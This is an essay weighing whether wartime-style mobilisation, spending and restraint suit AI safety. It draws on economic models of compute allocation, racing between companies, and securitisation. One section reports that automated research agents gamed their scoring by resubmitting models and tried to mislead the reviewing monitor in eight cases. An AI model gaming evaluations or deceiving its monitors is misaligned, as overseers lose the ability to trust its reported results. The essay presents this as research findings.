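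Hunt's argument about side effects doesn't depend on the two being equal. He thinks that lenders who put trillions into data centres will have less to lend to small businesses and households, and that AI companies will eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars from the government. That may happen, but for now the spending on AI resembles an investment boom much more than a wartime economy. Private companies decide what to build, and the government hasn't ordered them to stop making consumer goods such as refrigerators.

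The comparison also appears in arguments that a government should mobilise to build advanced AI before its rivals do. Hunt expects leaders to say that national survival is at stake and to ask for sacrifices, and he thinks this would mainly serve to justify the build-out. Calls for an "AI Manhattan Project" often have the same aim, though the name comes from a crash programme. Such a mobilisation would speed up the technology that people in the safety debate consider dangerous, and it would compete with them for engineers and chips.

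## Whether more money and compute would buy AI safety

Jones and others have estimated how much people should be willing to pay to remove the risk from AI, but people who agree about the size of that risk disagree about whether spending more would make AI safer.

### The self-interested case for wartime investment

People on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, have argued for wartime investment in AI safety without appealing to future generations or even to altruism. The argument has five premises:

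1. Safe AI that could do all human work would raise economic growth from about 3% a year to about 100%, and would let medicine stop ageing.
2. Lack of safety is what holds this back, so solving safety sooner would bring it sooner.
3. Spending much more would solve safety sooner.
4. This could happen within a few decades, while many of the people who paid for it are still alive.
5. People want to maximise the logarithm of their consumption, added up over the next hundred years with some discount for delay.

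The logarithm means each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, as when h is 1 in the Ramsey rule. To take invented figures, suppose the boom would otherwise begin in 20 years and last for 20, and people discount future well-being at 3% a year. Giving up 30% of consumption for the next ten years loses 3.1 units on the logarithmic scale, and bringing the boom forward by one year gains about 5.6. Bringing it forward by about seven months would therefore make up for the loss, even without counting longer lives.

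If h is 2, though, the extra year of wealth is worth less than a tenth of the sacrifice, and the argument then depends on AI extending people's lives.

Premise 2 is only partly true. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a registration statement in which Anthropic says it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep pace. But companies have not waited for a general solution to alignment, and if they build powerful AI without one, safety spending would make people more likely to survive the boom but would not bring it sooner. The spending is still worthwhile, but as insurance, which is the case Jones makes for it.

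A selfish person would also prefer that somebody else paid. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* (EA is effective altruism) adds a little altruism to Jones's model, about as much as countries show in their foreign aid budgets, and finds that this roughly doubles the best level of spending. But valuing other people's lives more does not make the spending more effective, so premise 3 still has to be defended separately.

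### Knowing what to buy

Absorptive capacity is how much extra money or labour a field can take in before the results per unit fall sharply. In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers, Lee more or less assumes that AI safety has plenty of it. Lee compares about $800 billion of yearly American military spending with about $0.1 billion for AI safety. Anyone who accepts this 8,000-fold difference, Lee argues, must think the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller. If military risk equals at most an 8% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, the AI risk would have to be 0.001%. Superforecasters put it at about 2%. Someone who sees even a 0.05% chance of coming to agree with them should already put the risk at 0.001%, since 0.05% of 2% is 0.001%.

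A commenter objected that a government need only believe that its next dollar does 8,000 times as much good in the military. Lee addresses this in a footnote, assuming that a 10% larger budget would reduce either risk by a similar percentage. Even if there is only a 50% chance that AI safety works this way, the expected effect is half as large, which makes little difference to an 8,000-fold gap.

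That is a decent argument for the first few billion dollars, but it doesn't extend to a military-sized budget. Going from $0.1 billion to $800 billion takes about 94 successive increases of 10%. If each removed a tenth of the remaining risk, the risk would end up about 20,000 times smaller. Hardly anyone expects that, so the returns must fall at some level of spending, and the letter doesn't provide a way to find that level.

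Another commenter said we know how to spend money on an army, by buying more of what we have and researching better weapons, but that it isn't clear how to buy AI safety. Lee replied with the example of a country that discovers its enemies are building drone swarms that can cheaply destroy its tanks and aircraft carriers. The experts disagree about what to do, and every defence they have tested has failed. Lee argued that the country surely wouldn't respond by cutting its military budget a hundredfold.

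The commenter would look for competent people and fund what they recommended, but insisted that money alone does not produce anti-drone technology and that "concrete plans translate into a budget". Lee answered that the first people to study biology did valuable work even though they had no idea what modern medicine would look like.

Lee is right that research nearly always starts without a known solution. But early biology was cheap, and giving it a third of the economy would not have helped it much. The country in the example can also test its weapons by firing at a drone. Nobody can safely run a test in advance to answer the hardest question in alignment, which is how a system far more capable than its overseers would behave if it could escape their control.

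When the commenter pressed for a plan, Lee suggested better security at AI companies, promising but expensive alignment methods, grants to universities, public education, and a reserve fund to compensate workers and businesses if governments ever had to shut AI down. Lee calls this a vague possibility and expects that others could do better. Of these items, the reserve fund, which isn't research, could most easily absorb a wartime budget.

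A shortage of people, as well as of ideas, limits the field's growth. Some newcomers to AI safety reportedly wait a long time for a mentor. If the field had 1,000 researchers who could each train one newcomer every two years, it would double every two years and take more than 13 years to reach 100,000 people, however much money was available. Higher salaries could attract experienced engineers sooner, but AI companies compete for the same people.

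### Current spending

Lee cites a 2023 overview that put worldwide spending on AI safety at $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion a year. That figure is probably far too low now. Anthropic estimated, from best-effort labels covering one week in 2026, that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. Gan reports that the company spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of the year. If all the rest was research, Anthropic spent about $240 million on safety compute that quarter. The true figure may well be lower, because the rest includes free users and internal use, but one company may now spend more on safety compute than the whole field spent on everything in 2023.

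Spending on AI as a whole is still far larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, more than 700 times what Anthropic would spend on safety computing in a year at the rate above. Not all of the $725 billion is for AI, and many of the data centres will serve customers instead of training new models.

Publications are an even rougher guide to how much safety work companies do. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to classify the companies' publications by title. It warns against drawing strong conclusions from the difference between Google DeepMind and its rivals, because a paper listed in an index is not equivalent to a post on a company's front page.

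A government could get computing power for safety without taking it from the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. But one per cent of American output is about $300 billion, two-fifths of what the four companies planned to invest, and a sudden order of that size would raise chip prices for everyone, including safety researchers. Researchers outside the companies would also need access to the most advanced models, which money alone may not get them.

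### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems can do alignment research, a shortage of experts matters less, because a funder can buy computing power instead. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine AI agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and closed 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a week.

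A larger test followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten known faults in language models. These included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy), and obeying harmful requests that someone has disguised (jailbreaks). For each fault, the procedure was as follows:

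1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel. Each proposed a way to train the fault out of a small open model, and wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring system read the code. It rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used test data.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
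5. A separate program scored the model on three to five public tests of the fault, and disqualified it if its general abilities had clearly declined.
6. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on each test is the share of the possible improvement it achieves. For example, a method that raises a model from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean across the tests, so a single test with no improvement makes it zero.

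For each fault, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly all cases, to simulated conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

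Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unfair. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could keep improving theirs. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. The result is stronger evidence that agents can cheaply search through many plausible methods than that their ideas are better than people's.

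In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the early version's alignment score to 65% in 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version scored 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score came from the same kind of simulated conversation that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve. Two of the three researchers are also affiliated with Anthropic, which makes both models.

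The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, most often by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by luck. Eight cases involved attempts to mislead the reviewing system. None of these became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

All this applies to faults that people can already measure. An agent has no target to work towards if nobody has noticed the fault or built a test for it. When people have to judge the work themselves, they can miss an automated researcher's errors. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic is "least certain" whether anyone can solve alignment once AI systems fully design their own successors, because rare faults might compound across generations.

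The study is also weak evidence that AI safety could absorb a wartime budget. The search for a fix used five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each, for a total of $960 plus the cost of training. More agents might repeat one another, since 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. Larger training datasets didn't improve the scores.

Harder faults could cost much more to find. Chen and colleagues expect some to appear only when a system works on its own for days, so researchers would need many long runs to see them. If each of 150 attempts took 1,000 chips for a week, at a hypothetical price of $3 per chip-hour, the search would cost about $76 million. A few thousand such searches would cost hundreds of billions. Safety researchers could therefore usefully spend very large sums on computing power, provided that someone can tell which results are good.

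The same automation also speeds up AI development in general. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. If automation helps safety research and general AI development equally, it doesn't give safety a lead.

### Gan's model of where the compute should come from

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks who should give up compute for safety research, and when. In Gan's scenario, one AI company goes through an 18-month "takeoff", from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms top human experts. At first the company uses 50% of its compute for capability research (making models more powerful), 5% for safety research, and 45% for serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

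The danger is a permanent loss of human control. Gan divides it into state risk and transition risk, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner do. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger in proportion. The probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H),

where H is the danger added up over the whole takeoff. Gan imagines a regulator who makes H as small as possible without costing customers more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or delaying any advance by more than a year.

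The table shows what happens if the probability of catastrophe starts at 75% and all the extra safety compute comes from customers.

| Policy | Share for safety | Share for customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| One change of shares | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | over a third at first, falling to 5% | the remaining half, less safety's share | 51.0% |

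If the probability starts at 25%, the twelve-stage policy lowers it to about 14%. This is the same result with a different starting probability, because H falls by nearly half in both cases.

Spending early works better for two reasons. In the scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the rise in capability. A discovery that halves all later danger removes half of the total if researchers make it at the start, but only three-eighths if they make it at the midpoint. Using compute for safety early also takes less away from customers, because the company has fewer chips and its models are less useful.

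Extra compute for safety research could come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers immediately reduces the services they get but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous advance, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up when the takeoff ends. If customers could use all of that compute as soon as it was freed, the delay would be a large loss to them, and the extra safety compute should come from customers. If they couldn't, some of it should come from capability research too.

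The answer changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the compute, because slowing that research then causes less delay. By Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. Gan concludes that a company in this position should slow its capability work instead of rationing its customers further. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the share for research could be below 64%.

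Larger sacrifices bring diminishing returns. Giving up 11.5% of services lowers the probability by 24 percentage points. Tripling that sacrifice lowers it by another 17 points, and doubling it again lowers it by only 13 more, even when the regulator can also slow capability research.

None of these figures is a forecast. The paper is a preprint by Gan alone, who used Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulation. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and 25% is the bottom of the range Gan considers. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the group's judgement that strict safety rules could cut the 75% to 40%. With these inputs, safety research at its original 5% share already halves all later danger every eight months.

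The model largely assumes that spending more compute on safety research makes AI safer. If that research is a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are unchanged, the probability of catastrophe starts at 98%, and nearly tripling the share of compute for safety lowers it only to 97%. The model is therefore more useful for deciding where the compute should come from, if safety research works, than for showing that the research works.

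The advice to spend early also depends on the main scenario's assumption that more capable models don't make safety research any more productive, even though they make capability research ten times as fast by the end of the takeoff. The automated-researcher study gives some reason to doubt this assumption. Gan calculates that early spending could stop being best only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the takeoff. In that case, a company that expects much better automated safety researchers in a year might reasonably save some of its effort for later.

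### Promised shares and spillovers

Proposals to reserve a share of resources for safety are older than Gan's model. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. In May 2024 it disbanded the team responsible for that work. The pledge covered only compute that OpenAI already had, so its share of the total would have shrunk anyway as the company acquired more. If a company's compute doubles every six months, 20% of the original amount is 1.25% of the total two years later.

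In 2024 Bengio and many colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Research takes 55% of compute at the start of Gan's scenario, so a third of that would be about 18% of all compute, somewhat more than the best constant share in the table. A third of research compute is also far more than the 6% that Anthropic estimated for itself.

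A more recent proposal from IFP, an American think tank, would take effect only if automated AI research passed a threshold of severe risk. Incentives would then move compute and skilled staff out of the dangerous work and into either serving customers or making further automation safer. By contrast, the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 reserves no compute for safety, as Gan notes.

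Any such rule has to define safety research, which is hard because safety work can also make AI more capable. Training a model not to invent facts makes it both safer and a better product. The system that Chen and colleagues built to improve scores on safety tests could probably improve scores on other tests too. A company that had to spend a third of its research budget on safety would have good reason to label work it already wanted to do as safety research. An inspector who could see exactly how the company used its chips might not be able to tell which work had been relabeled.

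Lee compares amounts to answer the worry that safety funding speeds up AI. If the letter brought in $1 billion for safety and another $1 billion for capability research, safety funding would rise at least sixfold, but capability funding, which Lee puts at $200 billion or more, would rise by at most 0.5%. This is a good reply for $1 billion, but not for a mobilisation that spends 5% of American output, or $1.5 trillion a year, on safety. If a fifth of that work also advanced capability, it would add the equivalent of $300 billion a year to capability research.

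How much spillover matters also depends on whether the resources for safety are new or taken from capability research. Gan tests a case in which each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. Moving ten units from capability research to safety then reduces capability work by the equivalent of eight units, while buying ten new units for safety increases it by two.

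## Enemies, restraint and emergency powers

During the Second World War, people accepted rationing, conscription and government orders about what their factories could make, largely because an enemy was trying to defeat their country. An AI system that escaped human control would endanger people everywhere, including in the country that built it. A government that wanted similar sacrifices for AI safety would therefore have no enemy nation to blame, and might be tempted to treat another country as the enemy to win public support.

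### A danger to everyone

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states so rarely make an extraordinary effort to protect humanity as a whole. His dissertation, summarized in the Effective Altruism Forum memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, covers three cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. Sears argues that the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree, because no world body has the authority and the means to act for humanity.

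Leaders who see a dangerous technology itself as the threat have a reason to limit it together. If they are more afraid that a rival will get it first, each tries to stay ahead. In Sears's theory, which fear is stronger depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have influence, and what the leaders themselves believe.

Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, argued that treating existential threats as matters of national security could make them worse. A country that fears its neighbour's tanks can protect itself by building more tanks. But if two countries fear each other's AI and hurry to build their own, both are in more danger, because a badly aligned American system could kill Americans as easily as a Chinese one could.

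Sears proposed a framework called existential security, which aims to protect humankind over many generations. States would work with global institutions and rely partly on mutual restraint and resilience (the ability to withstand disasters). This framework fits the danger from AI better than national security does. But by his own account, states protect humanity only when the great powers agree, and a better definition of security doesn't give them a reason to trust each other.

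### Calls for an AI Manhattan Project

American officials have used the wartime comparison to argue for winning the AI race. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) gives two examples. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to get advanced AI as fast as possible. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". Later that year, the executive order that launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, compared the mission's urgency to that of the original project.

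Gibbons thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is useful in one respect, as a warning against giving a single person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that other people might use to harm millions. Unlike a nuclear weapon, though, a released model does its damage through the people who misuse it. She argues that the American government needs space and time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

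The Manhattan Project shows how a race can outlast the reason for it. The United States started building the atomic bomb partly out of fear that Germany would get one first. By the end of 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued.

The best reply is that the rivalry with China is real, and that a lead can allow more time for safety. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China so that American companies can develop their models more carefully and still stay ahead. President Trump cites the same rivalry to argue for lighter rules. The effect of a lead on safety depends on whether the leader uses it to slow down.

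ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. Chinese companies can train on the output of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and benefit from stolen secrets. If American companies slowed down, the Chinese would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that American companies would probably lose part of their lead, but not all of it, if their computing power were limited. If they held finished models back for longer, the gap might even widen, though this would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies.

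This is a good answer to the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead. But a lead of six or seven months is short compared with the delay that safety might require. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing through an 18-month takeoff like the one in Gan's earlier work on computing power. If one rule held all three to the speed that was best for them jointly, the takeoff would last 69 months. The extra 51 months are nearly eight times the American lead. These figures are only illustrative, and if Chinese companies slowed down too, each month of delay would shrink the lead by less than a month. Even so, a delay of several years would probably need China's agreement.

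### Asking companies to hold back

War economies are known for producing more, but many of the AI safety proposals of 2026 asked companies to do less or to delay their work. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. It pointed out that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

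Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. A second essay followed on 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five principles for American legislation:

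- Companies would assess the risks before they trained a model or used it internally, as well as before they released it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the authorities could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with much the same access as employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build later ones.
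- The authorities could stop a company from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until its safeguards had improved to match.

Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and plans to move more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for part of the delay. Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model in research on later ones, less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants the law to require. OpenAI's leaders answered the second essay by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence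 could become.

Some critics object to letting the industry set its own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower one. A bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and permanently ban superintelligent AI (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He also believes that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism instead of arguing for it.

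Restraint was part of the war economy too. The 1942 ban on making civilian cars freed factories for weapons, much as Anthropic's delay frees engineers for safety work. But the ban applied to every American carmaker, so no company lost customers to a competitor by obeying. It also worked whether or not German factories kept making cars. A limit on AI development is different because a dangerous system built abroad would threaten everyone, including the people who had accepted the limit.

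### Why one company's restraint achieves little

Gan's model illustrates how much it matters that a rule covers everyone. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI models more capable. All three would lose everything in a catastrophe, but each company counts only its own share of the loss that its speed might cause. Being first also improves a company's chance of winning a large commercial prize.

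The second incentive is the stronger one in the main scenario. At racing speed, a further month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (H in Gan's earlier model) by 0.083. With the model's discount rate of 0.25% a month, a company that counted only a third of the hazard and didn't care about winning would accept the delay if it lowered the hazard by at least 0.0075. The actual reduction is 11 times that, so companies in the model must be refusing the delay because they fear losing to a rival.

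The model can't show that this fear is so strong in reality. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of competition to produce that figure. Executives who thought the danger was small would also move fast.

When the companies race, the probability of catastrophe in this scenario is 75%. A speed rule that applies to all of them lowers it to 4.1%. If only one company adopts the slower speed, its rivals slow down only partly, and the benefit is much smaller. Competition would also disappear if every company published its discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

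Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September. It has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. Audits could still make the companies more careful. But even if each company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%.

The companies met officials on 3 December to agree on deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are to hire outside auditors and announce how they will monitor their models by the end of the year, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

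### When rivals can restrain each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government to force them. Their model works as follows:

1. Each company chooses a speed of development between 0, a pause, and 1, full speed. It can change its speed at any time.
2. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1.
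3. There is no danger as long as neither company gets ahead of safety. Once the leading company does, a disaster could happen at any moment, and the danger may grow as the gap widens.
4. A disaster ends both companies' profits permanently. Until then, a company's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

The companies can race, which means always developing at full speed, or pace themselves by staying level with safety. A racing company's capability grows faster than safety by 1 − g. If both companies race, their profits grow faster than if both pace themselves, by (1 − g)(α − β), where β is subtracted because each company's progress takes some business from the other. If one company is certain to race, the other gains (1 − g)α by racing too.

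The outcome depends on how these two numbers compare with the rate at which disaster would strike if the companies raced. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the two numbers are 0.5 and 1 (the units of time are arbitrary).

| Rate of disaster when racing | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The companies can't keep to a safe pace, because either would earn more by racing |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Both may pace themselves or both may race, depending on what each expects of the other |
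| Above 1 | Pacing can last, but permanent racing can't, because a company gains by slowing down even if its rival won't |

In the middle case, both companies would prefer the safe outcome, but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in which a company with a small lead slows down, lets its rival catch up, and then finds that the rival will not slow down. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, and a company that expected even this small loss would not slow down.

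Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so companies can keep to a safe pace at a much lower level of danger. Spending on safety research and limits on speed may therefore support each other, if the spending speeds up safety. In the model, starting early also helps, because the leading company keeps racing if safety is already far behind. It would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

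Secrecy makes cooperation harder. A company that can hide its progress for a time L can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices. With g at 0.5, a year of secrecy gives it a lead worth six months of full-speed development. In the middle case, if the danger also stays below the upper threshold however far ahead of safety the companies get, pacing can last only when L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten L, which supports the third of Amodei's principles.

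The model probably makes cooperation look easier than it is in one way, because both companies know how dangerous racing is and how far safety has advanced. Real executives disagree about both, and an agreement could fail because one thinks the danger is in the top row of the table and the other thinks it is in the bottom row. But the companies in the model care only about profits. If their leaders also cared about everyone else's lives, they would have more reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

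International restraint has some precedents. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites the 1976 convention against using changes to the environment as a weapon. The United States had tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and the convention seems to have curtailed further research. But AI is a harder case, because companies expect to earn enormous profits from it.

### Public consent and an end date

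A visible enemy helps governments ask for sacrifices, and everyone knows those sacrifices can stop when the enemy surrenders. American defence spending collapsed within two years of the end of the war. Victory over the risk from AI is hard to define. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that cooperate keep pace with safety indefinitely. Real companies might satisfy a regulator that one model is safe and then have to start again with a more capable one. Any sacrifice would therefore have to be one that people could accept for decades.

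If prevention works, the public also sees no disaster, and may wonder why it had to pay. Cremer and Kemp are fairly optimistic about voters, because they think voters are unlikely to accept a risk that could kill many of them. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching measures, and people often become more concerned and readier to act after studying a subject together. Experts even complain that the public is too cautious about genetically modified crops and nuclear power.

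This is better evidence that voters would support limits on AI companies than that they would accept rationing or much higher taxes. Few people would notice if a company delayed training its next model by six weeks, whereas spending 5% of output on AI safety would affect almost every household. It may therefore be easier to win political support for restraint than for a wartime budget, at least until the limits affect jobs, investments or services people use.

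### Securitisation and emergency powers

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures seem justified. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, trace the theory to scholars known as the Copenhagen School. One of them, Ole Wæver, used it partly as a warning. Many of his colleagues wanted governments to treat the environment and poverty as security issues, and he thought they had not considered how "us and them" thinking would affect the politics of those subjects.

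Hobson and Corry think Sears's framework could have similar effects even though it puts humanity in place of the nation. Somebody has to decide what humanity needs, and a powerful state could present its own interests as everyone's. They also distinguish threats from risks. A threat, such as an approaching army, is direct and urgent, while a risk is a condition that might lead to harm in the future. The number of such conditions has no obvious limit, so emergency measures against them could spread widely.

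Cremer and Kemp give historical reasons to worry about emergency powers. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it became the basis of a large surveillance network. Fear of a sudden nuclear war helped to justify letting the US president launch nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments with more emergency powers written into law had higher death tolls, even after the researchers accounted for the size and severity of each disaster. The study doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths, since those governments may differ in other ways, but it gives no support to the idea that such powers save lives.

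Cremer and Kemp's main example from the literature on existential risk is a proposal by Bostrom. He imagines that someone might discover a technology that makes it easy to destroy civilisation, and suggests that preventing its use could require constant surveillance of everyone. People might have to wear devices with cameras and microphones so that officials could intervene before anyone acted. Cremer and Kemp fear that an aspiring autocrat could use this argument even though the discovery is hypothetical. They add that the states and companies that would run such a system are often the ones that create the dangers.

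The rules proposed for AI in 2026 are much less intrusive. Only a few companies can afford the very large data centres needed to train the most advanced models, so inspectors could watch those companies without watching the public. That might no longer be enough if people learned to train dangerous systems on ordinary computers.

A mobilisation also doesn't have to rely on emergency powers. Legislatures can pass ordinary laws with expiry dates, as Congress did when it set up wartime price controls in 1942. It had to renew the controls repeatedly and removed most of them in 1946. But an expiry date doesn't guarantee that a power will end when planned. Congress gave several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers an expiry date of 2005, then extended some of them until 2020. The price controls ended partly because the war was over and people wanted to buy things again. A law against AI risk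 would lack that pressure, so legislators would need to review it even if nobody was demanding its repeal.

Cremer and Kemp's argument is compatible with strict limits on AI. They criticise the field for recommending alignment research while paying too little attention to moratoriums, bans and democratic control of the technology. They want citizens' assemblies to discuss any major measure, and a wider group of ordinary people to approve it. This process would be slow, a serious drawback if AI companies are close to automating their own research, but governments could hold the discussions before an emergency begins.

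### What the climate debate suggests

Climate campaigners have also called for mobilisation on a wartime scale. *Is Wartime Mobilisation a Suitable Policy Model for Rapid National Climate Mitigation?* (Delina and Diesendorf, 2013) compares such proposals with what several countries did in the Second World War. It finds useful lessons about finance and labour, but also severe limitations in the wartime model, because wartime governments bypassed democratic processes. *Torn between War and Peace* (Kester and Sovacool, 2017) criticises the use of war as a model for peaceful climate action.

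Climate change fits the wartime comparison better than AI safety does in some ways. Governments can order a certain number of wind turbines, as they once ordered aircraft, and can measure the fall in power stations' carbon dioxide emissions. Workers can learn to install solar panels much faster than most people could learn alignment research. Wartime lessons about raising money would apply to AI as well, but those about labour would be less useful. Climate policy also shares some political problems with AI safety, since it has no enemy to defeat and every country benefits when others make the sacrifices. Wartime powers could force companies at home to comply, but would not stop factories abroad from burning coal or foreign companies from training more powerful models.
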